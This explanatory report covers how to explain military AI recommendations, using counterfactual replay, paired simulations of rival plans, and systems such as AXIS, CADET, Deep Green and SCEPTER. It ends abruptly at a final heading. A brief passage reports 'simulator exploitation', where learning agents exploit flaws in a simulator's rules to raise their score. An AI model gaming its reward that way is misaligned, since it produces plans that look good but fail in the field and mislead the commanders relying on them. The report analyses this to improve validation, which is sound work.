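*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) defines the counterfactual as the most similar situation in which the policy would choose a different action. If s is the actual situation and π(s) is the action the policy π chooses in it, the counterfactual is the situation s′ that minimises the distance d(s, s′), subject to π(s′) ≠ π(s). The distance is the sum of the differences between numerical facts, plus 1 for every other fact that differs.

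Suppose a system recommends delaying an attack when six tanks are ready and there is fog. It would recommend attacking with eight tanks in fog, or with six tanks in clear weather. Adding two tanks counts as a distance of 2 and clearing the fog as a distance of 1, so the system gives the fog as its reason because that is the smaller change. If the software counted tanks in pairs, the two changes would tie. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that the result depends on how the designer divides the situation into facts. The smallest change also may not be the most useful one, because a commander can find two more tanks but cannot lift the fog.

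The software finds the smallest change by testing every situation one step away, then two steps away, and so on. This search also shows how stable a decision is. In a simple taxi game, a trained agent's decision to pick up a passenger held in a group of only three neighbouring situations, which differed only in the passenger's destination, while a decision to drive south held in 125. A small number isn't necessarily a fault, since a taxi should pick someone up only in exactly the right place. But if a recommendation to attack would change with one tank fewer, someone should check the tank count.

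### Necessary facts and sufficient facts

The reason for a decision can mean either a necessary fact or a sufficient set of facts. A fact is necessary if changing it alone changes the recommendation. A set of facts is sufficient if it still produces the recommendation when all other facts are removed. The reasons Debrief gave for using weapons were necessary, because the pilot program would have done something else if any one of them had been absent.

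Suppose that software recommends a convoy's route. It recommends the eastern road if the western road is mined or its bridge is down, and today both are true.

| Western bridge | Western road | Recommended route |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Mined | East (the actual situation) |
| Intact | Mined | East |
| Down | Clear | East |
| Intact | Clear | West |

Changing one fact at a time covers only the second and third rows, where the recommendation stays the same. Debrief's procedure would therefore report neither the bridge nor the mines, although together they are the whole reason. Either fact is sufficient on its own, so the recommendation changes only when both change.

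This problem is probably common in military use, because intelligence staff look for a second source. If a drone and a patrol both report the same tank, and either report would be enough for the software, removing one doesn't change the recommendation. Removing facts one at a time therefore works worst for the recommendations with the most support.

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, found the same pattern in a simulated car that crashed on a track with obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track. Removing obstacle 3 from the full track did not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 prevented it. Yaacov and colleagues conclude that sufficient sets are useful for reproducing a failure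 and necessary sets for avoiding it. In the convoy example, an investigator can reproduce the recommendation with only the broken bridge, but a commander who wants to use the western road has to repair the bridge and clear the mines.

They also use a measure that gives redundant facts partial credit. A fact's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary set that contains it. A fact that is decisive on its own scores 1. The bridge and the mines score ½ each, but testing one fact at a time would in effect have given them both zero.

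The result can also depend on which value replaces the changed fact. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes a program that suggests outings. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. On a hot day it would suggest the beach, but on a mild day it would still suggest the cinema, so there is no plain answer to whether the suggestion depended on the temperature. Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method can't always return an explanation if it must name only facts from the actual situation and guarantee that every possible change to those facts would alter the decision. An explanation should therefore give the new value as well as the fact, as in "at eight tanks, the advice would have been to attack".

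### The cost of testing combinations

A system can deal with redundant facts by removing them in combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. With 20 facts there are 20 single removals, 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and just over a million subsets altogether. If each replay takes one second, the single removals take 20 seconds, the pairs take a little over three minutes, and all the subsets take 12 days.

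Software rarely has to test every set of facts, because it can start with the smallest sets and stop at the first one that changes the decision. When Yaacov and colleagues did this for tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles, the search took between 159 and 3,169 simulated runs, depending on the track. They then tried a shortcut in which the software removes random groups of obstacles 50 times to estimate each obstacle's responsibility for the crash. It then removes obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash no longer happens, and puts back any that didn't need to be removed. This took between 52 and 2,305 runs. The shortcut needed fewer runs on every track, though in one case it only cut the number from 340 to 324.

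Testing related facts as a group takes even fewer runs. Debrief first tested whether the enemy aircraft mattered and only then examined its attributes. Grouping can also reveal redundant facts. In the convoy example, removing everything about the western route in a single run would change the recommendation. Staff could then test the bridge and the mines separately and together.

### Learned flight agents

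The simulated pilot of 1994 followed written rules. Newer flight agents learn a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program practises in a simulator and receives numerical rewards for good results. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) explains one such agent with a chart that compares the average reward for each action the agent chose (the "factual" action) with the reward for each alternative (the "counterfactual" actions) over 1,000 simulated episodes. In situations where the agent shot, shooting earned more than any alternative.

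Although this experiment shares Debrief's vocabulary, it changes the action instead of the facts, so it cannot show whether the agent fired because of the target's distance, its heading or something else. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes between asking what the agent would have done with different facts or goals and asking which actions would have led to a better outcome. Answering the second question requires simulating the alternatives. An average over 1,000 episodes also can't establish that shooting was right in the one engagement an investigator is examining.

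### Edited situations that the model has never seen

Changing the facts is harder with a learned policy than with Debrief, because a neural network usually needs a number for every input, so an input can't simply be deleted. Setting an aircraft's speed to zero, for example, describes a fighter jet motionless in midair. The network will still produce an action, but its training included nothing like this, so the action is weak evidence of how it uses speed in ordinary flight.

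One solution is to train a second network to produce realistic edits. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) did this for video games, requiring each edited screen to resemble a real one. According to *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), these edits changed the agent's action as intended in only 17 to 28 per cent of cases, compared with 46 to 70 per cent for the newer paper's method. A display could therefore give users a false explanation if it shows an edit without first running the policy on it to check that the decision changes.

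Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared the two main approaches on 100 decisions by an agent that moves bicycles between rental stations. A network trained for many hours to generate edited situations produced each one in under a millisecond, but 18 per cent of them were impossible, for example because a station held more bicycles than it had room for. Three methods that searched only for situations the simulator could reach produced no such errors, but took between 35 and 191 seconds per answer, which is acceptable in an after-action review but far too slow for air defence. The test for impossible situations used only three rules, and a test for battlefield situations would need many more.

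The search methods also need a simulator that engineers can reset to any earlier moment, a function Gajcin and colleagues had to add to theirs. With it, one of their methods can search backwards for what would have had to happen for the agent to decide differently. Officers ask a similar question in an after-action review.

### Answers that vary between runs

A language model's answers can vary even when the facts stay the same, so replaying its decision, like the deletion test, takes repeated runs. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) cautions that a single pair of runs cannot establish what one action caused.

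*ReplayRCA* (2026) separates the effect of a changed action from chance by using a control, much like a placebo in medicine. The software repeats an agent's recorded steps and checks that every result matches the original exactly. It then replaces one action and lets the agent continue. For comparison, it returns to the same point, repeats the original action and lets the agent continue from there. Only the difference between the two sets of runs counts as an effect of the change. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) instead describes saving the random draws the model used to choose its words and reusing them with an edited request. This removes the model's own randomness from the comparison, but the software still has to estimate the randomness in the outside world.

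Agents that take many steps are harder to replay because an early change affects everything after it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the option that a web-browsing agent had chosen first and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent made the same choice as in the original run in only 28 per cent of cases, and by then the two runs were often on quite different pages. Such a replay can show that the first choice mattered, but it can't isolate the effect of a fact that came up later. To test a later fact, an investigator has to restore the original run to the point where that fact came up.

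Replay is still worthwhile because reading the transcript instead works badly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the best method identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14 per cent of the time. But a replay is only as reliable as its reconstruction of the original situation. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that developers should measure how accurately their tools restore that situation, and criticises one tool for reporting no such measurement. Debrief's confirmation step served much the same purpose in 1994.

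Random variation also increases the number of replays needed. Testing 20 facts singly and in pairs takes 210 replays if the system always gives the same answer, but 2,100 if its answers vary and staff run each test ten times. If staff accept any difference that chance would produce one time in fifty, 210 tests of facts with no influence would yield about four apparent reasons. Staff should therefore repeat the tests that stand out, using fresh runs, before they tell a commander that any of those facts was the reason.

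## How can a simulation show why one course of action is preferred to another?

Replay shows which facts led a system to its recommendation, but a commander who had another plan in mind usually wants to know why the system recommended its plan instead. Researchers call the answer a contrastive explanation. It names a difference between the two plans and leaves out whatever they share. If both plans depend on the same fuel convoy, the convoy is no reason to prefer one to the other, even if it is vital to the operation.

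The reason for preferring a course of action depends on the alternative. The reason for choosing the northern bridge over the southern one may be where the enemy keeps its reserve, while the reason for acting today rather than tomorrow may be the weather. The software therefore needs a way to identify which plan the commander has in mind. If it compares its recommendation only with its own second choice, the explanation may not address the commander's question.

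A simulation can produce an answer in four steps.

1. **Fix the situation.** Both plans start with the same units, supplies, terrain and intelligence.
2. **Run both plans** against the same enemy and the same chance events, and repeat this many times with different chance events.
3. **Compare the outcomes**, pair by pair.
4. **Find where the runs diverge**, and test whether that difference caused the result.

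In the second step, the enemy's starting position, its orders and the rule by which it responds to what it sees must be the same for both plans. A sensible enemy will still move differently against a northern crossing than against a southern one. Chance events, such as rain or a broken-down vehicle, come from random numbers, and each kind of event needs its own list of them. With a single shared list, one extra artillery shot in the northern plan would use up the number that decides the weather in the southern plan, and from then on the chance events in the two plans would no longer match.

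### A river crossing, run 200 times

In an invented example, a brigade has to cross a river by nightfall. The software recommends the northern bridge, but the commander prefers the southern one. The staff simulates both plans in 200 pairs of runs.

| | South succeeds | South fails |
|---|---|---|
| **North succeeds** | 90 | 40 |
| **North fails** | 20 | 50 |

The northern plan succeeds in 130 of 200 runs (65 per cent) and the southern plan in 110 (55 per cent), so north leads by 10 percentage points. Part of that lead could be due to chance. The lead comes entirely from the 60 pairs of runs in which only one plan succeeds, 40 for north and 20 for south. Its standard error is √(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/200) / 200, or about 3.8 points. The 95 per cent interval, which is the lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 2.5 to 17.5 points.

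If the staff had run each plan 200 times with separate random events, the interval would have been wider, from about 0.5 to 19.5. They would have needed about 330 runs of each plan to match the precision of the paired runs. Pairing helps because both plans face the same conditions, so a storm that would ruin either plan does not count against only one of them. Neither interval allows for errors in the simulator or its model of the enemy, and extra runs would not correct those errors.

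The two success rates, 65 and 55 per cent, could also come from very different sets of battles.

| | Both succeed | Only north | Only south | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crossing above | 90 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| North never does worse | 110 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| One plan always works | 40 | 90 | 70 | 0 |

In the middle row, the commander has no reason to choose the southern bridge if success is all that matters. In the bottom row, the right choice would succeed every time, so almost any effort to find out what separates the 90 from the 70 would be worthwhile. A display showing only the averages would look the same in all three cases.

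For the actual crossing, the staff sorts the pairs by what happened in them and finds that the weather matters a great deal.

| Weather | Both succeed | Only north | Only south | Neither | North's success rate | South's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (150 pairs) | 78 | 38 | 4 | 30 | 77% | 55% |
| Heavy rain (50 pairs) | 12 | 2 | 16 | 20 | 28% | 56% |

The road to the northern bridge is unpaved, and in the simulation heavy rain turns it to mud. The commander's plan to use the southern bridge is therefore better by 28 points in wet weather. The software recommended the northern bridge because it assumed a 25 per cent chance of rain, but above about 45 per cent the southern bridge becomes the better choice. A commander can check that threshold against the morning's forecast, which would not be possible if the software reported only that "north leads by 10 points".

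The 38 dry pairs in which only north succeeds need a different explanation. In a typical pair, an enemy drone spots the column at 05:10 and the enemy reserve sets off. The reserve reaches the southern bridge in 50 minutes, when half the brigade is still waiting to cross. It needs 90 minutes to reach the northern bridge and arrives too late to stop the crossing. The longer journey looks like the reason the northern plan succeeds, but after an hour the two runs differ in hundreds of details, most of them irrelevant. To test this explanation, the staff moves the reserve 40 minutes closer to the northern bridge and reruns those pairs with everything else unchanged. If the northern plan now usually fails, the travel time mattered. As with replay, the staff should then confirm the findings about the rain and the reserve with fresh runs.

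The answer to the commander is now that, unless rain is likely, crossing in the north is better because the enemy reserve takes 40 minutes longer to get there. The staff can also compare casualties in the 90 pairs where both plans succeed. The 50 pairs where neither succeeds are a reason to look for a third plan.

The comparison is a high-fidelity account of the system's own reason if the system chose the northern bridge by running these simulations. If a language model instead recommended the northern bridge after reading a file of reports, the simulation is only a separate argument for the same plan.

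### AXIS: a language model that questions a simulator

In the river example, the staff decided what to change in each rerun. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model makes that decision. When a user asks why an agent did something, the model sends queries to a simulator before it writes an answer. The table's right-hand column applies the four kinds of query to the river crossing.

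| Query | What the simulator does | Possible military use |
|---|---|---|
| **add** | Places a new agent in the scene, with a starting point and a goal | Add an enemy battalion behind the northern bridge |
| **remove** | Takes an agent out from the start | Remove the enemy reserve |
| **whatif** | Makes an agent take a stated action at a stated time | Send the brigade to the southern bridge at 05:00 |
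| **what** | Reports an agent's state or action at a stated time | Find out where the reserve was at 06:00 |

AXIS first converts the recorded scene into text, including named manoeuvres such as a lane change. The language model then writes one query. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the new events as text, along with scores for how well the agent did. The model uses these to draft an explanation and choose its next query. It can stop when it judges it has enough information, and must stop after ten rounds; on average it used about five. Finally, it combines the results into one explanation.

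In one test scenario, a car moved into the left lane. A "what" query shows that a neighbouring car was moving from the left into the first car's lane. With the neighbour removed, the first car stays in its lane. A "whatif" query shows that keeping the first car in its lane makes the drive less safe and less efficient. AXIS's explanation is that the car changed lanes because its neighbour had blocked its path. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly attributed the lane change to the neighbour moving ahead and creating space.

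The "remove" query in this example does much the same as Debrief. Only the "whatif" query can compare a commander's plan with the machine's, because it overrides the agent's decision and shows the consequences.

AXIS draws on a psychological theory of how people choose which cause to mention. When a drunk driver hits a tree, people are more likely to blame the drinking than the tree. If they imagine similar journeys, the driver tends to crash when drunk but not when sober, and a drunk driver would probably have crashed even without that tree. Similarly, rain stands out in the river example because the northern plan's results change with it across many versions of the battle.

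Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten simulated driving scenarios, each with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, evaluated the explanations, and no people took part. It compared each explanation with an expert's account, rated its correctness from 1 to 5, and used it to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the language model alone and the second is for the same model with AXIS.

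| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, which is encouraging, but the smallest gain, reported as 7.7 per cent, was only from 3.00 to 3.23. The prediction results are less convincing. The judge predicted the next action correctly 53 per cent of the time with no explanation, and did slightly worse with the AXIS explanations from two of the models. The standard errors on these percentages are around 10 points, so many of the changes could be due to chance.

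The comparison also favours AXIS because, for each question, the researchers used the judge's own scores to pick the best explanation from any round, while the language model alone had no rounds to pick from. A real user would see the final explanation without knowing whether an earlier draft was better, and the drafts did not improve steadily. In one round, Llama queried a vehicle it had not tested before, then based its explanation on that result alone and left out its earlier findings.

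The failures are more worrying for military use than the averages. When another driver behaved irrationally, the language models mostly ignored it, and they never ran a "whatif" in which someone broke the rules. When a vehicle was hidden behind a building, they either missed its influence or treated every other vehicle as hidden too. An enemy commander hides forces and tries to do the unexpected, so a military version would face both problems constantly.

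AXIS also runs only one simulation per query. That may be enough for a short traffic scene, but not for a battle in which luck plays a large part. If a language model simulated each river plan once, with the same random events in both runs, both plans would succeed or both would fail 70 per cent of the time. Only the southern plan would succeed 10 per cent of the time, and the model could then write a fluent explanation of why the software's recommendation was wrong.

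### CADET and the single line of play

Armies compared plans in this way long before language models. In a US Army wargame, a few staff officers work through a plan action by action, estimating how the enemy would react and deciding how to respond, which can take two to eight hours. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, a program begun in 1996 that did the same work on a laptop in about 20 seconds. A commander supplied the outline of a plan, with up to about 20 main tasks, and CADET expanded it into as many as 500 detailed actions with timings, routes, expected losses and supplies.

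CADET wargamed each action in three steps: the action, the enemy's reaction and the counteraction. For example, when a unit had to move forward through a friendly unit's positions, which exposes both to shelling, CADET checked for enemy artillery within range. If it found any, it added a bombardment as the reaction, then locating the guns and firing on them as the counteraction. CADET stopped there because its developers found further steps too uncertain to be useful.

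At each point, CADET followed its rules to one reaction or set of reactions without trying the alternatives. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that if the chosen reaction would be a blunder in the circumstances, an intelligent enemy would avoid it, and much of the plan would then rest on a mistake. They accepted this risk in return for speed and transparency. They had considered a planner that searched for the enemy's best reply, but doubted that users would be comfortable with countermoves chosen in a way they might not understand.

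A staff could run the northern and southern plans through CADET and compare the expected losses, fuel and timing. This would be a limited kind of contrastive explanation, because it would show only one course of events for each plan. It would leave out the 40 pairs that only the northern plan wins and the 20 that only the southern plan wins.

The developers tested CADET by having nine officers grade battle plans without knowing who or what had produced them. On a scale where 5 meant typical Army quality, the plans made with CADET averaged 4.2 and those made by human staffs averaged 4.4. The CADET plans took about 0.4 person-hours each, including light editing by a retired officer, against an estimated 16 for the human ones. Individual grades had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference in quality. The test also did not measure whether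 anyone understood the reasons for the plans.

CADET displayed its plan as a synchronisation matrix, a table with time along the top and functions such as logistics down the side. Officers use these tables routinely, yet they had difficulty following the ones CADET generated. The matrices were unusually large, but Kott and colleagues also suspect that the format may work well as shorthand for one's own thinking and badly as an account of someone else's. An officer who planned a barrage for 05:30 remembers its purpose, whereas someone reading CADET's table sees only the time and the guns. A complete list of steps will therefore probably not be enough to show staff why the machine recommends its plan.

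### Deep Green and the choice of futures

In 2007 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, requested a system called Deep Green that would simulate many possible sequences of moves instead of one. Nextgov's *The Network is the Battlefield* (2007) quotes the request, which called for "many qualitatively different possible futures". The programme manager, Colonel John Surdu, explained in AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* that officers would sketch their options on a screen and describe them aloud. A component called Blitzkrieg would work out how all sides' options might combine, and another called Crystal Ball would use reports from the battle to update the likelihood of each future.

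Surdu complained that existing combat models favoured the middle of the statistical curve. When two forces met, these models calculated a spread of casualty figures. Blitzkrieg was meant to separate outcomes that would call for different decisions. One side might collapse quickly, or it might withdraw and leave the other to decide whether to pursue, or both might suffer heavy losses and pull back to regroup. A commander can prepare for each of these outcomes, but an average of the three gives them little to prepare for.

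Deep Green was also meant to keep comparing the options after the battle began. In the river example, if heavy rain starts before the brigade commits to a bridge, the 150 dry pairs no longer apply. South is now ahead by 28 points, and a system like Crystal Ball should alert the commander to the change. One of the programme's performance measures was how early the system could give such an alert, and Surdu said he would not know how early that was until the software existed.

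A commander would have been able to explore some of the branches directly. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid* describes a planned tool called "Sketch to Decide" for trying out "what ifs" and their probabilities. Accounts differ on who would supply the options. Surdu insisted that people would generate them and the software would explore the results, while ISI, a research institute at the University of Southern California, expected the system to generate options for all sides. This matters for explanation because officers who wrote both plans already know what each was meant to achieve.

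All of this describes what DARPA wanted. In the first year or so, the software was meant to analyse three options for friendly and enemy forces and present the results within 30 minutes. By the end of the third phase, it was meant to do this within three minutes. Meeting those targets would have shown that the software was fast, but a separate experiment would have been needed to test whether officers chose better plans after seeing the simulated futures.

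### SCEPTER and the newer designs

In SCEPTER, a more recent DARPA programme, the software also generates the plans. DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes software agents that search simplified models of a battle for "novel and surprising" courses of action. More detailed simulators and human reviewers then check a few of the best. ExecutiveGov (2022) reported that the programme would run for 36 months in two equal phases, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning* reports a $12 million contract for the second phase.

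According to DARPA, SCEPTER explores scenarios with up to 10,000 agents at between 10,000 and 100,000 times real speed. At the lower speed, a 24-hour battle takes just under nine seconds to simulate, and 200 pairs of runs would take about an hour. Doing enough runs for a good comparison may therefore no longer be a serious obstacle. However, these speeds depend on the simplified models. If the detailed simulator checks only the winning plans, the explanation of why a rejected plan lost is still based on the simplified models. To explain the choice, the staff would need to run the rejected plan through the detailed simulator too.

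SCEPTER aims to give people a small number of courses of action that they can interpret. An officer may understand what a plan involves and still not know why it ranked above another, particularly if the software selected it mainly because no human would have thought of it. DARPA's public description does not mention a way for planners to enter their own plan and compare it with the machine's, and it gives no test results apart from the claimed speeds.

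The Air Force has claimed that its AI tools outperformed human planners in a battle-management experiment, according to a report listed in Rwizi's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 8)*. Such a result would be a good reason to want the software's advice, but it would not help a planner decide when to overrule it.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* proposes the published design closest to the four steps at the start of this section. Its software would indicate the phase in which an advantage appears, which is roughly the point where paired runs diverge. The paper reports no experiment and leaves validation to future work. Three of its design choices would also limit what the explanations could contain.

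The simulation wargames the friendly options against the most likely enemy plan. US Army staffs may also test a course of action against the most dangerous enemy plan. The option that wins against the likely plan can be the one that fails worst against the dangerous plan, and a commander who sees only the first comparison cannot tell whether it does.

For large formations, the design reduces each unit to an index of combat power, because simulating every vehicle would be impractical. The software could then report that the northern brigade's index fell sharply at the river, but not that the brigade's bridging vehicles had broken down, because the simulation contains no bridging vehicles.

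The paper also proposes replacing today's rule-based wargames with models trained on doctrine, historical battles and plans that experts judged to be best. Such a model might predict outcomes more accurately, but the staff would have no rules to consult. When two runs of a rule-based wargame diverge, an engineer can look up the rule responsible. If a learned model shows the northern crossing failing at 07:00, the staff would have to change one fact at a time and rerun the battle to find out why, much as Debrief did with its pilot.

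## When does a simulated demonstration mislead?

A simulated demonstration misleads when people treat success in the simulator as proof of success in the field. Suppose software shows a commander that the northern crossing succeeds in 65 per cent of simulated runs. The staff can confirm that figure by running the simulation again, but more runs cannot show how often the crossing would succeed against a real enemy.

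Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive shows how much a simulation can differ from the real operation. According to Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine’s counteroffensive failed* (2023), the US military was deeply involved in planning and simulating the attack. The Washington Post's *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine* reports that in the simulations' best case, Ukrainian forces would reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the commander of Ukraine's ground forces attended several of these simulations. When the attack began in June, the goal was to advance about 14 kilometres in the first 24 hours. After 100 days, Ukraine had retaken about 20 kilometres. The soldiers had expected minefields, but The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls* reports that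 the density of the mines surprised them.

This is weaker evidence against the simulations than it first appears, partly because they showed a best case rather than a forecast. The Pentagon had also wanted to attack in mid-April, before Russia could strengthen its lines further, and to concentrate on one axis, while Ukraine's leaders wanted to attack at three points. The plan that US officials favoured was therefore never tested in the war. A commander who sees a simulated victory should ask what date and enemy defences the simulation assumed, because both may have changed since.

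### Physics that the simulator leaves out

In August 2020, DARPA broadcast the finals of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI agents in simulated air combat. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) reports that an agent from the company Heron repeatedly got behind a human F-16 pilot. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator they built for the contest and concludes that AI agents could surpass human experts.

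That conclusion holds for the simulated fight, but Aviation Week's *DARPA* lists several ways a real one would differ. In the simulation, the agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which let it exploit its very precise control. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, rather than by firing a gun.

Heron's agent also relied on close, head-on passes. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* explains that US pilots in training normally may not face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other. This rule prevents accidents, but it also matters in combat because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris. An agent learns to avoid debris only if its simulator includes debris or penalises the risk. Otherwise, operators who watch an accurate replay of the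 simulation can still learn a tactic that would destroy both aircraft.

### A planner that finds the flaws

A simulator's flaws become more dangerous when software searches for the plan with the highest score. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the term "simulator exploitation" for this problem, in which a learning program will find even tiny errors in the physics or rules if they raise its score. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a robotic fish, describes a low-fidelity simulator as reliable only within roughly the range of movement for which engineers measured its settings. Anything the simulator cannot penalise is "free reward". For example, if the river simulator does not model traffic jams, the search will favour plans that send far too many vehicles over one bridge.

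A simulator that makes better predictions can still mislead. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move, so that a policy can learn to walk in simulation. Singh adjusted 18 copies of a published network using new data, then tested the resulting policies in a separately built physics model. All 18 copies predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. By analogy, a combat model that accurately predicts losses in a single firefight may still produce bad plans for a whole battle.

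A more promising check was to take a policy already known to walk and run it in each simulator. This ranked the simulators well in a secondary test. The military equivalent would be to run a past operation with a known result through the combat model. Singh's study covered one robot with one gait and used no hardware, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

Some policies work despite being trained in a faulty simulator. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers discovered a bug in their training environment only after the policy had intercepted targets in real flight. It performed only slightly worse in the corrected simulator. The fish researchers limited their policy to a handful of swimming parameters, so the simulated physics had to be right only for the movements those parameters could produce. They never tried an unrestricted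 policy on the real fish, so it is unclear how much the limit helped. An army could similarly restrict the search to manoeuvres that its units have practised, but this would exclude many of the surprising plans that programmes such as SCEPTER look for.

Plans that never fail in simulation can also differ in ways the simulation doesn't show. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), racing drones trained by two methods never crashed or collided in simulation, but in real flights, drones trained by one method failed substantially more often than those trained by the other.

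### The wrong enemy

A wrong assumption about the enemy can reverse the ranking of plans. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested seven plans for an air attack against three simulated opponents. Against the simplest opponent, Plan 3 did best, with an 84 per cent success rate, and Plan 1 did worst, with 62 per cent. Against an opponent that tried to predict the attackers' movements, Plan 1 did best, with 90 per cent, and Plan 3 did worst, with 50 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspect that decoys fooled this opponent. Against a third opponent, trained to concentrate on the bombers, both plans succeeded 53.3 per cent of the time.

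The exact figures deserve some caution, because the paper specifies 100 runs per plan and a rate of 53.3 per cent cannot come from 100 runs. Huang and colleagues also treat the opponent that defeats more plans as the better test. A tougher opponent helps find weaknesses, but it isn't necessarily more realistic. Theirs learned from data produced by the same simulator, so its accuracy there is weak evidence of how a real air defence would behave.

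Averaging an agent's win rate over opponents can hide how much it depends on the opponent. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) reports a scenario in which a wargame agent based on a language model won every game against one opponent and none against the other, for an average win rate of 50 per cent.

In a variation on the river crossing, suppose the northern plan succeeds in 65 per cent of runs if the enemy reserve moves south and in 35 per cent if it does not. The southern plan succeeds in 55 per cent either way. If p is the probability that the reserve moves south, the northern plan's overall success rate is 0.65p + 0.35(1 − p), or 0.35 + 0.30p. This exceeds the southern plan's 0.55 only when p is greater than two thirds.

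| Probability that the reserve moves south | North succeeds | South succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 55% |
| 80% | 59% | 55% |
| 67% | 55% | 55% |
| 60% | 53% | 55% |
| 0% | 35% | 55% |

The threshold is so high because choosing north gains 10 points if the reserve moves and loses 20 if it stays. The reserve therefore has to be twice as likely to move as to stay.

The 60 per cent row shows the danger of simulating only the most likely enemy action. The enemy is more likely to move south, so the software would simulate only that move and show north ahead by 10 points, when north is actually behind by 2. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* warns that manoeuvre plans based on inaccurate predictions of the enemy may fail, but its own design has this weakness.

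A commander would learn more from being told that the northern plan is better only if the enemy reserve is more than two-thirds likely to move south than from watching a replay of the plan succeeding. The software could find a successful run to replay whatever the enemy does, since the plan succeeds in 35 per cent of runs even when the reserve stays put. Knowing the threshold, the intelligence staff can investigate whether the reserve is likely enough to move.

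It also raises the question of why the enemy would move its reserve south. Doing so does nothing to stop a southern crossing and makes a northern one much easier, so an enemy with the same figures would leave the reserve where it is. The northern plan depends on the enemy making a mistake, and the commander may need to cause it, for example with a feint at the southern bridge. A replay shows the reserve driving south but gives viewers no prompt to ask why.

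A rough estimate of this probability is enough in most cases, because the commander has to judge only whether it is above or below two thirds, and close to that threshold the two plans are almost equally good. A precise estimate may be impossible, since CSET argues that uncertainty about what the enemy will do can never be fully eliminated. A more serious difficulty is that the threshold also comes from the simulator. If the simulator overstates the northern plan's success by 5 points in both cases, the true threshold is 83 per cent. Staff should therefore present the threshold as approximate.

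### Why the winning plan looks too good

The plan with the highest score tends to look better than it is, even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose the software tests 20 plans, each with a true success rate of 60 per cent, and runs each one 200 times. Chance gives each score a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the winning plan appears to succeed about 66.5 per cent of the time. The error grows with the number of plans.

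| Equally good plans tested | Average score of the winner | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60% |
| 3 | 62.9% | 60% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 71.2% | 60% |

The remedy is to run the winning plan again with new random events and report only the new score. On average this will be 60 per cent, because the luck that helped the plan win does not carry over. Reusing the original events would reproduce that luck. With 200 new runs, the 95 per cent interval is about 7 points either side of the result; with 2,000 it is about 2. Huang and colleagues specify a fixed set of 100 random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events, and rank their plans by the results. A winner's score from such a set will usually be too high. Giving every plan the same chance events reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because the plans share only some of their luck.

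Faults in the simulator make the problem worse. Suppose all 20 plans would succeed 60 per cent of the time in the field, but the simulator overrates some and underrates others. If these errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and stay the same in every run, the winner's simulated success rate will be about 11 points too high on average. Fresh runs will remove fewer than 4 of those points, because the search has selected a plan that the simulator overrates every time.

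### When the explanation comes from the same simulator

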